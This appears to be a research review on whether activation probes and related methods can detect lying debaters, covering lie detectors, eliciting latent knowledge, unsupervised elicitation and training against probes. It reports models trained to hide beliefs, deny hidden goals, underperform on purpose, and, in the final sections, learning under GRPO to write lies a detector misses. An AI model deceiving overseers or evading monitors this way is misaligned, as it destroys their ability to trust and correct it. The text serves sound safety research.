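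The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression whose advantage comes from its training examples. Von Klinski and colleagues used simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Alongside plain and negated statements, they included questions that followed a prompt telling the model always to answer incorrectly. They paired each question with a right and a wrong answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. In these examples, the wrong answer follows the instruction and is also far more likely than the right one, so the probe can't rely on compliance or likelihood as a substitute for truth. Fitting on allies and rivals served the same purpose for single letters, while this method applies to whole sentences.

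The probe's perfect scores on the three confounder tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed its examples to remove those confounders. The 0.976 score is better evidence, since none of the probe's examples involved a persona. Its AUROC on the persona data was at least 0.900 in all three models. But other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

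The same-prompt comparison is also the most like a debate of these tests, because a debater's true and false claims follow the same instructions. But the researchers inserted the true answers, which the persona would be unlikely to have written. In a debate, Alice makes her own true claims about the program and picks them because they help her case. The study also used single short answers and models of at most 70 billion parameters.

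### Does a model believe the role it plays?

A probe can detect that a model is arguing against its beliefs only if arguing a side doesn't change those beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues asked whether models that play historical figures come to represent the figures' beliefs as true. For Charles Darwin, for example, they used false statements he would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on similar topics he would have rejected. They scaled the output of a truth probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

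Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it a convincing Darwin, but moved the probe's scores for statements he would have believed only 0.05 towards "true". When someone challenged such a claim, the model stood by it 14% of the time. Persona prompts also had little effect on the probe's truth scores overall, but they consistently raised the scores of the figure's own errors relative to other false statements.

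More intensive training had larger effects. After several stages of training built a written character description into the model, the shift was 0.124 and the model defended the figure's errors 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, here on bad medical advice, makes a model broadly malicious. The shift was 0.28 for statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities, and the model defended 56% of its false claims across all topics.

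Probe scores correlate weakly with whether a model defends a statement. Models fine-tuned on a persona defended about 7% of the statements that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. This suggests that the probe measures something relevant to what the model will defend.

If an assigned side works like a persona prompt, a probe should still mostly be able to read the debater's default belief. Long training on winning debates might have a deeper effect, more like the character training. The result also depends partly on how researchers take the reading. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly placed each statement in the user's message and read the activations at its last token, though placing it in the model's own reply made little difference. For debate, this suggests both reading the debater's activations while it writes and probing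 a copy of it on one claim at a time, as in cross-examination.

### Lies by models with known beliefs

Cooney and colleagues wanted examples where they could show what a model believed, so they began with prompted lies in 31 open models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. Each model had answered the question correctly under a neutral prompt before it received an instruction or a motive to lie. They tested four lie detectors, including the Goldowsky-Dill probe and a probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?". All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

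Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that seven families of earlier models trained to deceive believed the opposite of what they said. A model that has only learned to repeat a false sentence isn't lying, so a probe that doesn't flag it hasn't failed. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide a belief. One reasoned that its user was a woman and used feminine word forms when it translated into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers checked for the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning and, for some models, in tasks unlike the training examples.

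| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROCs fell less, which suggests that part of the problem was the cut-off. The researchers had set it so that the probes flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. A cut-off set on ordinary conversations could cause the same problem in debates.

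A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82. It had an unfair advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to select the examples. They describe a circularity that would affect debate experiments too. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it claims is already a form of lie detection, so the test cases can only include lies that some other method can reveal. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

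Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave a more optimistic answer in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicts a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation, and fitted their probes on about 153,000 of them. Some of the probes combine activations from six layers and many tokens. They also added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and used the difference between the two scores. Subtracting the scores cancels any effect the conversation has equally on both, which could help if debate prompts shift every score in the same direction.

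The researchers then tested lies that nobody could identify from the conversation alone. One of these tests resembles assigning a debater a side. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times, then added a hint that led it to a different answer. Their most flexible probe distinguished these answers from the model's usual ones almost perfectly in Qwen3.5 models of 9 billion parameters or more.

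Hollinsworth and colleagues also used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. The answers were open-ended, as in a debate. In all but the smallest model tested, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the test included only answers that a judge model had rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, and much of what debaters write would probably fall in between.

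Finally, they questioned eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the study by Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms at mathematics. They argue that this last model may not have believed it was underperforming, because its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of it doing so.

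A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "No" and "Yes". This had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, so any test of probes in debate should include it. More elaborate probes don't reliably improve on logistic regression. They helped considerably on one large model, Kimi K3, but *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports only mixed gains from four alternatives.

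One of the eight models may not have had a single belief about its own goal. It steered business customers towards a fictional company that rents out computing hardware and denied doing so, but behaved normally with users on a free plan. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers, but only 2% of its responses when it gave free users the same denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the version of the model that talks to free users may "believe" it has no such goal. If so, a debater that fully adopts its assigned role could pass a probe while contradicting its default belief.

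### What carries over to long arguments

The main lesson is that a debate probe's training examples should include true and false claims on both sides, made under the same instructions, so that the probe can't separate them by compliance or usefulness to the assigned side instead of by truth. The persona results give some reason to hope that a simple linear probe trained this way would work on new subjects.

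Length alone doesn't seem to stop probes from working. Hollinsworth and colleagues used theirs to monitor coding agents over many steps, asking a question after each step, and the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting work on a hidden task. But that kind of misbehaviour is often visible in the agent's actions. On the longer runs, general questions produced false alarms, so the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. A question like "Did you respond truthfully?" may be similarly vague after a speech with 30 claims, particularly for a debater that is openly playing a part.

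Averaging a deception probe's scores over a whole speech can hide a lie. Suppose Alice writes 400 tokens, and a false sentence takes up 20 of them. If the probe scores those tokens 0.9 and the others 0.1, the average is only 0.14. Taking the highest score would find the lie, but each additional sentence would add another chance of a false alarm. Probing each claim separately avoids both problems, but someone has to decide what the claims are. Many of them will be inferences or judgements about how strong the evidence is, and the model may have no consistent default belief about those.

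None of these studies tested a model facing an opponent. In a debate, Alice reads Bob's claims before she speaks. Many of them contradict hers, and she may quote them to reject them. A probe might react to a false statement that she is only quoting. She could also change her mind. Von Klinski and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and colleagues showing that a model's representations of truth can change substantially over a conversation. If Bob persuades Alice that three nodes need a total of at least 5, her default belief from before the debate is out of date. A probe that disagreed with that earlier belief might be detecting an honest change of mind, or it might have stopped working, and the published tests can't show which.

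### Readers that produce text

Someone has to choose the statement that a truth probe tests, but newer tools can describe what the activations contain without that choice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One turns activations into a written description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

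For a debater, such a tool might produce a phrase like "defending code that fails on small inputs" even if no one had thought to ask about small inputs. Anthropic used it while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, the tool's training rewards reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A fluent sentence about what Alice is thinking could mislead a judge more easily than a score of 0.62. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings against other methods.

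The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool, lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. It estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect what comes later and averages these effects over many pieces of text. In a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that groups similar activations, fits each group separately and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. This version is better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. If Alice had worked out that the smallest total is 5, the lens might show "5" while she argued for 3, but it could equally show "5" because Bob had just mentioned it.

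Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to this kind of work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that recent models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their outputs and written reasoning are less useful for monitoring. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. The team also investigates why Claude misbehaves, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

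## How the idea depends on eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers fit a truth probe on statements they know to be true or false, but debate is meant for questions that people can't settle. The probe therefore has to keep tracking the model's beliefs on questions where nobody can check its readings. Getting it to do so is a version of an older problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't verify the report.

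### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Its predictor takes a camera's view of the room and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then looks for plans whose predicted videos people would approve of.

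Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, but the predictor must somehow represent the picture and the theft to predict it correctly. To try to find out whether the diamond is still there, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. They train the reporter on simple scenes in which people are sure what happened.

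Two different reporters would answer all the training questions correctly. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. They agree whenever the person is right, so nothing in the training data favours the translator. If the people who labelled the scenes made a few mistakes, training would even favour the simulator, because the simulator would reproduce those mistakes. The two reporters' answers differ only when a video fools people, in which case the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

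### What the judge will believe

A truth probe is a very simple reporter that uses a weighted sum of the debater's activations to report whether a statement is true. A weighted sum can't simulate a person, but the probe could still report what a person would believe if the debater has already worked that out. Debate training rewards claims that the judge will accept, so a trained debater's activations may well represent whether the judge will believe a statement as well as whether it is true.

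Suppose researchers fit a probe on debates about short programs that the judge can check. The judge ends up believing the true claims and rejecting the false ones, so the probe could fit the labels by tracking either the truth or the judge's beliefs. Alice, a debater, then defends a long program with a flaw that she knows about and the judge will never understand. A probe that had learned truth would flag her, but one that had learned the judge's beliefs would pass her because the judge was going to believe her false claim.

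This is harder to fix than the confusion between the true answer and the assigned one. Researchers could stop those two from always matching by assigning debaters the false side of questions with known answers. Using questions that experts can answer but the judge can't would help in a similar way here, but only partly.

| Who can answer the question | What the labels can separate |
|---|---|
| The judge and the experts | Nothing, because truth, the judge's belief and the experts' belief all agree |
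| Only the experts | Truth from the judge's belief, but not from the experts' belief |
| Nobody | Nothing, because there are no labels |

Christiano and colleagues consider a remedy in which a trusted person operates the vault's machinery, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the scenes. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would then get some answers wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate an ideal viewer who checks for every trick a person could invent, and it would still miss a trick that relies on physics no person understands. Giving people AI assistants means the reporter has to simulate a more capable viewer, but it doesn't remove the problem.

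One partial check needs no labels. Researchers could tell Alice that her judge is a novice, then repeat the debate and tell her that the judge is an expert. The truth about the program is the same in both debates but the judge's likely belief differs, so a truth probe's score should hardly change. A probe that tracks what the best experts would believe could still pass this test.

Some evidence suggests that models represent truth separately from other people's beliefs. In their study of historical role-play, Sturgeon and colleagues fitted one probe for truth and another to distinguish falsehoods that people of an era believed from falsehoods that they didn't. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so a high score on one did little to predict the score on the other. They could fit both probes because historians know what people believed and what is true. Sturgeon and colleagues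 caution that their truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it.

### Simple readings and early ones

When two readings fit the labels equally well, researchers can choose a method that favors one of them. Christiano and colleagues consider several such methods and, for each, look for a case where it fails.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" starts with a preference for simplicity. A translator needs only a dictionary from the model's concepts to human ones, whereas a simulator needs a full model of how a human sees the world. A linear probe takes this preference about as far as it can go. But the dictionary could become very complicated if the model thinks in unfamiliar terms, for example if it represents a room as particles and someone asks how many people are in it. Simplicity also gives a debate probe little protection if the debater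 has already computed what the judge will believe, because a linear probe can then read either that prediction or the debater's own belief.

Another option is to have the reporter read only the predictor's early steps. The predictor normally has to work out that the diamond is gone before it can predict what the camera will show, so this restriction should make it easier for the reporter to report the theft. The counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, and who will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. The predictor can then work out that people will think the diamond is safe before it works out whether the thief takes it. Similarly, a debater facing a judge who can't read code might represent "the judge will accept this program" at an earlier layer than "this program is correct".

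### Consistency instead of labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on a property of truth itself, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes every question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the activations for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" activations from the first group and the average "No" activations from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect which word was used. It then looks for a linear probe whose two probabilities of truth, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", minimise the average of

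[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. If the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two answers of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and answers of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change the loss, so the formula can't determine which end of the scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever direction was more accurate.

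CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe fitted with labels gave 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. A probe used on a debater would also need to stay accurate when the prompt makes the model's own answers less accurate.

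A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether a judge will answer "Yes" to it. It only has to give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The feature CCS finds therefore depends on which one is most prominent in the activations.

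Their experiments supported this. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, CCS and two other label-free methods fell to 50% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes had learned to tell the two words apart. When they inserted the opinion of a fictional expert, the probes predicted that opinion instead of the review's tone. In a subtler version, the prompt described a character who always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then repeated her wrong answers about companies, though the other methods mostly stayed accurate.

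Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes in the expert experiment may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched the one in the answer. Their theoretical objection, that people's beliefs are also fairly consistent, matters more for debate. A judge who comes to believe that the program is correct will also disbelieve that it is faulty, and adding more rules of logic wouldn't necessarily separate the judge's beliefs from the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many groups of people, because this helps predict what those people write.

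*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to reduce the effect of prominent distractions by sorting the activations into groups and normalising each group separately. CCS still depends on people to prepare its questions, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that even this method requires data with clear positive and negative cases.

### Models that researchers made unreliable

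In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test in which they knew both the truth and the model's false answer. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one name and to make a particular mistake when it contained another. For example, the mistake on addition problems was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. They fitted probes on easy questions that the models answered truthfully, then applied them to hard questions that the models had learned to get wrong.

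Mallen and colleagues scored each probe between two reference points. A probe trained to read the mistaken answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 for the truth, and a probe trained on correct answers in truthful contexts had 0.87. The best method, ordinary logistic regression on pairs of "true" and "false" answers, recovered 75% of that gap, or an AUROC of about 0.79. CCS recovered 54%, but only 15% when they fitted it on all the examples together, as it was designed to be used.

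The 75% result is encouraging because the correct answer and the model's own answer always matched in the examples used to fit the probes, so a probe could have learned to track either one. Most probes in the middle layers tracked the truth, while those in later layers were less predictable. However, the models' false answers came from simple rules triggered by a name. None of the models had learned to estimate what a judge would accept, so the experiment didn't test whether probes would track that estimate instead of the truth, which is the possibility that matters most in debate.

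Mallen and colleagues also tried detecting unusual processing instead of truth. They recorded how the probes at all layers responded to easy, truthful examples and measured how far new cases departed from that pattern. This method distinguished untruthful hard cases from truthful ones with an AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of untruthful answers. In debate, such a detector might also flag honest debaters whose arguments are unusual.

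### Newer methods without labels

Much stronger results without labels came in 2025, from a method that doesn't read activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a complete set of labels that fit together according to the model. Their score for a set of labels is

α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the others)) − (number of contradictions),

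where P is the model's own probability and α sets the balance between the two parts. If the labels on a set of mathematical solutions follow correctness, the model can guess any hidden label from the rest. If they are random, it can't. The penalty for contradictions prevents solutions such as labelling everything "true".

Fine-tuning Llama models on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on the true labels, both for checking mathematics and for spotting common misconceptions. The method also reached 80% accuracy at telling which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task where models outperform people. Human annotators reached 60%, so in this case, at least, the method didn't just reproduce human judgments.

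But the method can only find a concept that is already salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model. The method did no better than guessing at which poem was better. Their main experiments also used pretrained models, which had not been trained to persuade a judge. After training on thousands of debates, whether the judge will accept a claim might be at least as salient to a model as whether the claim is true, and labels based on the judge's acceptance would be just as predictable from one another.

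In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well unsupervised elicitation methods identify the truth when another feature stands out. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of mathematical solutions, one correct and one incorrect, and had a character in the prompt agree with one at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which suggests that another person's opinion is an especially strong distraction. When the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

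The agreeing character is the nearest thing in these studies to a judge with an opinion, although the models had no incentive to please the character. Two more of the tests by Canavan and colleagues resemble debate:

- **Few false examples.** When at least 99% of the computer commands used for fitting were safe, no label-free method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at recognising malicious ones. Debaters' claims could be just as lopsided, if most of them are true. A probe fitted on labelled comparisons of two numbers reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.
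- **Questions without answers.** The methods were about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics. A debater's speech contains many value judgements, and a probe might mark these as true or false with equal confidence.

Combining several probes, or label-free fitting with easy labelled examples, helped in some cases but not reliably. More elaborate searches did not seem to solve the problem either. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared the method of Wen and colleagues with simpler ones, and found that repeatedly feeding a model's own labels back to it as examples gave similar accuracy with much less compute. Canavan and colleagues add that a failure can go unnoticed, because people will use these methods mainly where they have no labels to check them with.

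In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) accept that a model will learn to satisfy its evaluator, and they try to use this. During training, they describe the evaluator's weaknesses in the prompt. Afterwards, they describe an evaluator without those weaknesses and hope the model will adapt to it. In debate, this would mean telling the debaters how easily each judge can be fooled, then asking for the answer that would convince a judge who can't be fooled.

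Harris and colleagues tried this on one-digit addition. A model judged whether a user's sum was correct, earning a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and a reward of s for agreeing with it. The prompt included the value of s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. After training, they set s to 0, and the model agreed with wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for training without the description. The method failed in three of nine runs. The test was also easier than ELK, because the training already rewarded the honest answer more whenever s was below 1. And a model asked to satisfy an ideal evaluator might still imagine a very well-informed person, which would make it a better human simulator rather than a translator.

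No method has solved the problem since. In August 2026, Anthropic still gave eliciting latent knowledge as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise, unlike failures such as deception, which have public benchmarks.

### A second model in place of the probe

Debate itself might draw out what a model knows. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) replaces the probe with a second model that has learned different things. If a debater withholds its best answer, it risks losing to an opponent that presents something the debater doesn't know.

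Young treats every possible answer as a point in a space and scores it by how far it reaches in one fixed direction. Each model can produce answers only within its own part of the space. Let K be the best score that the stronger model can reach alone, where 1 is the maximum. Let η measure how much of the scoring direction only the other model can reach. These two contributions are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the best score with both models is √(K² + η²), and the gain from debate is

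Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

| K | η | Best score with both | Gain from debate (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | about 0.806 | about 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |

When K is 0.8, η can't exceed 0.6, because a higher value would push the combined score past the maximum. Six times as much private knowledge produces about 32 times the gain, so debate between nearly identical models is hardly worth running. In Young's theory, debate is useless only when both debaters are copies of one model, because neither then has any private knowledge. Irving and colleagues saw it as convenient that the same model can play both debaters. Young also cites evidence that leading models' errors are becoming more alike.

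The result depends on strong assumptions. The score has to be a linear function of the answer's position, both models have to represent answers in the same space, and the debaters have to play optimally. Young also assumes, and doesn't derive, that debate gives access to everything either model knows. Most importantly, the judge is assumed to score every answer perfectly, so it needs no help from a copy of the debater. A weak judge may need that help. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one model played both solver and critic, and adding the critic largely stopped the solver from manipulating the judge. The result for copies therefore shows that they can't pool knowledge, but they may still help a judge find errors.

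A perfect judge also removes ELK's central difficulty, because the judge will believe exactly what is true. Young explains how competition could make a model reveal something that people can recognise as right once they see it. If Alice knows something that no judge could evaluate, the theory gives no reason to expect her to reveal it.

Competition can also prevent two models from combining what they know. Suppose the best answer needs contributions from two debaters, Alice and Bob, and Alice goes first. The answer scores 1 if both contribute, 0.6 if both defend only their own positions, and 0.2 if just one contributes. Each debater's payoff is this score plus a bonus for defending only its own position. With a bonus of 0.5, Bob would contribute if Alice had, because he would get 1 instead of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. But Alice gets 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 if neither contributes, so she defends her own position,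 Bob does the same, and the answer scores 0.6. In this example, the models cooperate only when the bonus is below 0.4. Training debaters purely to win could therefore stop them from combining the different knowledge that makes debate valuable.

As of March 2026, Young knew of no experiments on debates between models with different knowledge. Models fine-tuned on different subjects, such as medicine and law, would be a natural way to test them. An opponent with different knowledge could expose what Alice left out but not whether she believed what she said, so it would replace only part of what a truth probe is meant to do.

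### Would a solution make debate unnecessary?

If a reporter answered every clear question honestly, users could ask whether the tree-building program is faulty and skip the debate. In a talk abstract that Gerlach posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano argues that eliciting knowledge even in straightforward cases "would go much of the way towards safely deploying powerful AI".

Christiano and colleagues also think debate couldn't do the same job even if its other problems were solved, because it can only use knowledge that models can explain to people. Training a model to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. Similarly, the vault's predictor might know that the diamond is gone for reasons that no debater could explain with reasonable resources. A good reporter could still tell people it was gone,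 even if they didn't understand how the theft worked. On this view, debate is a temporary measure, useful only as long as people can follow the arguments.

One reason to keep debate is that an honest reporter would repeat the model's own mistakes. An opponent, particularly one with different knowledge, might correct some of them. The version of ELK that Christiano and colleagues try to solve is also limited to questions with definite answers, such as where the diamond is, and doesn't cover decisions such as whether to build the vault at all. For such decisions, they plan to combine a reporter with amplification, in which people use AI assistants to break a hard problem into parts that they can judge. Debate could play a similar role, with the reporter supplying facts and the debaters arguing about what follows from them.

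A partial solution to eliciting latent knowledge might work better with debate than without it. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the people and models it assists, as long as it makes different mistakes. Some researchers hope that debate, with interpretability tools to reduce the risk of deception, will be enough to train AI systems of moderate ability, which could then help to find a lasting solution. A probe would then only have to work on those debaters. Christiano and colleagues aimed for a method that works on any model because they feared that one designed for human-level systems could fail before anyone had time to replace it.

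## What happens when debaters are trained against the probe

A probe that reads a debater's beliefs correctly before training may not do so afterwards, especially if the training rewards low probe scores. The debater may become honest, or it may learn evasion, meaning it keeps lying without triggering the probe. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 produced both outcomes and give some idea of what determines which one occurs, though none of them trained debaters.

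### What the update rewards

Suppose researchers reward each of Alice's arguments with

r = w − λs,

where w is her share of the judge's votes, s is a deception probe's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training usually includes a KL penalty as well, which keeps the model's outputs close to those of the model it started from. The quantity to maximise is then

J = E[w − λs] − β KL(π‖π₀),

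where E is the average over the arguments Alice writes, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to an argument. The KL term is the average of log(π/π₀), and β is its weight. If training makes an argument 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, so with β = 0.1 that argument costs Alice 0.3 of reward.

In GRPO, an argument's advantage, A, is its reward minus the average for all the attempts at the same question. Like other policy-gradient methods, GRPO changes the model's weights in the direction A∇log π, which makes an argument more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Here are four arguments Alice might write about the tree-building program, which she represents as faulty, with λ = 1 and no KL penalty:

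| Argument | Votes (w) | Probe score (s) | Advantage without the probe | Reward with the probe | Advantage with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False defence that the probe detects | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| False defence that the probe misses | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Honest counterexample | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Honest but vague criticism | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

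The penalty discourages the detected lie and encourages the honest counterexample, as intended, but the lie that the probe misses has the highest advantage. If Alice had never written that lie, only the counterexample would have had a positive advantage. The reward reinforces an undetected form of deception only once it has turned up by chance. *In (Highly Contingent!) Defense of Interpretability-in-the-Loop ML Training* (Byrnes, 2026) makes the same point about deception probes in general.

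The probe's score depends on the weights in two ways, because they determine which argument Alice writes and also which activations she has while writing it. The full derivative of the average score is therefore

∇E[s] = E[s∇log π] + E[∇s].

An ordinary policy-gradient update contains only the first term. It treats s as a fixed number attached to the sampled argument, just as it treats the judge's votes. The penalty therefore acts on which arguments Alice writes, and the update doesn't calculate how to change the activations behind a given argument. Taufeeque and colleagues prove this in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), a study of coding models trained against deception probes. Activations can still change as a side effect, since the same weights produce both the activations and the text.

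Researchers can add the second term by backpropagating through the probe, calculating how each weight affects the score and changing the weights to lower it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning Systems Will Probably Look Like "Training on Interp"* (2026) explains why this tends to fail. A complicated behaviour probably involves much of the network, but the probe reads a single direction, so gradient descent can lower the score far more easily by rotating the activations slightly than by rebuilding the behaviour. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this while fine-tuning a small model on toxic comments. The probes lost little accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.942 to 0.958 compared with 0.974 when they weren't used in training. But the benefit was also small, with 35% of responses toxic instead of 38%.

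A third option is to use the detector only to label data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", to make the chosen one relatively more likely. If the detector helps determine which response is marked "chosen", it influences what the model learns without scoring the model's own attempts.

### When lying pays unless someone notices

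Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, compared DPO with GRPO in a setting where training rewarded undetected lies more than the truth. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an internal log shows that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful reply reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the information given.

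The detector was a logistic regression on middle-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B, fitted on 5% of the examples. It had an AUROC of 0.993. Cundy and Gleave varied its cut-off to change how many lies it caught. They then simulated reviewers who prefer a lie unless the detector flags it. When it flags a reply, an expert checks that reply. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. With these scores, the reviewers chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

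DPO trained the model directly on the resulting pairs. For GRPO, a separate reward model first learned to predict the reviewers' preferences, then scored replies written by the model being trained. The detector was not used again, so GRPO could exploit the detector's blind spots only to the extent that the reward model had learned them.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points, which is less than the truth earns when t is above one third. Above that rate, a model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should do better by being honest. But models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their replies when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, because they had learned to write the kind of lies it missed.

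| Training method | Lies the detector caught when labelling | Trained model's replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

These rates come from 100 test prompts. Before this training, the model lied in 22% of its replies, sometimes following instructions in the background information. DPO kept the lying rate below 25% at realistic detection rates.

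Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the methods mainly to exploration. GRPO sampled eight replies to each prompt and trained the model towards those that earned more reward. DPO used one prepared pair of replies per prompt, which made it hard for the model to learn what distinguished the lies that escaped detection. DPO models did lie more as the detector got worse, but the increase was gradual, much as it would be if they were responding only to reviewers choosing more lies.

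A more accurate detector reduces the reward for lying and leaves the reward model fewer undetected lies to learn from. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model exact labels showing which lies the detector had caught, GRPO needed a higher detection rate to produce honest models. This is a concern for more capable models, which may need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector catches.

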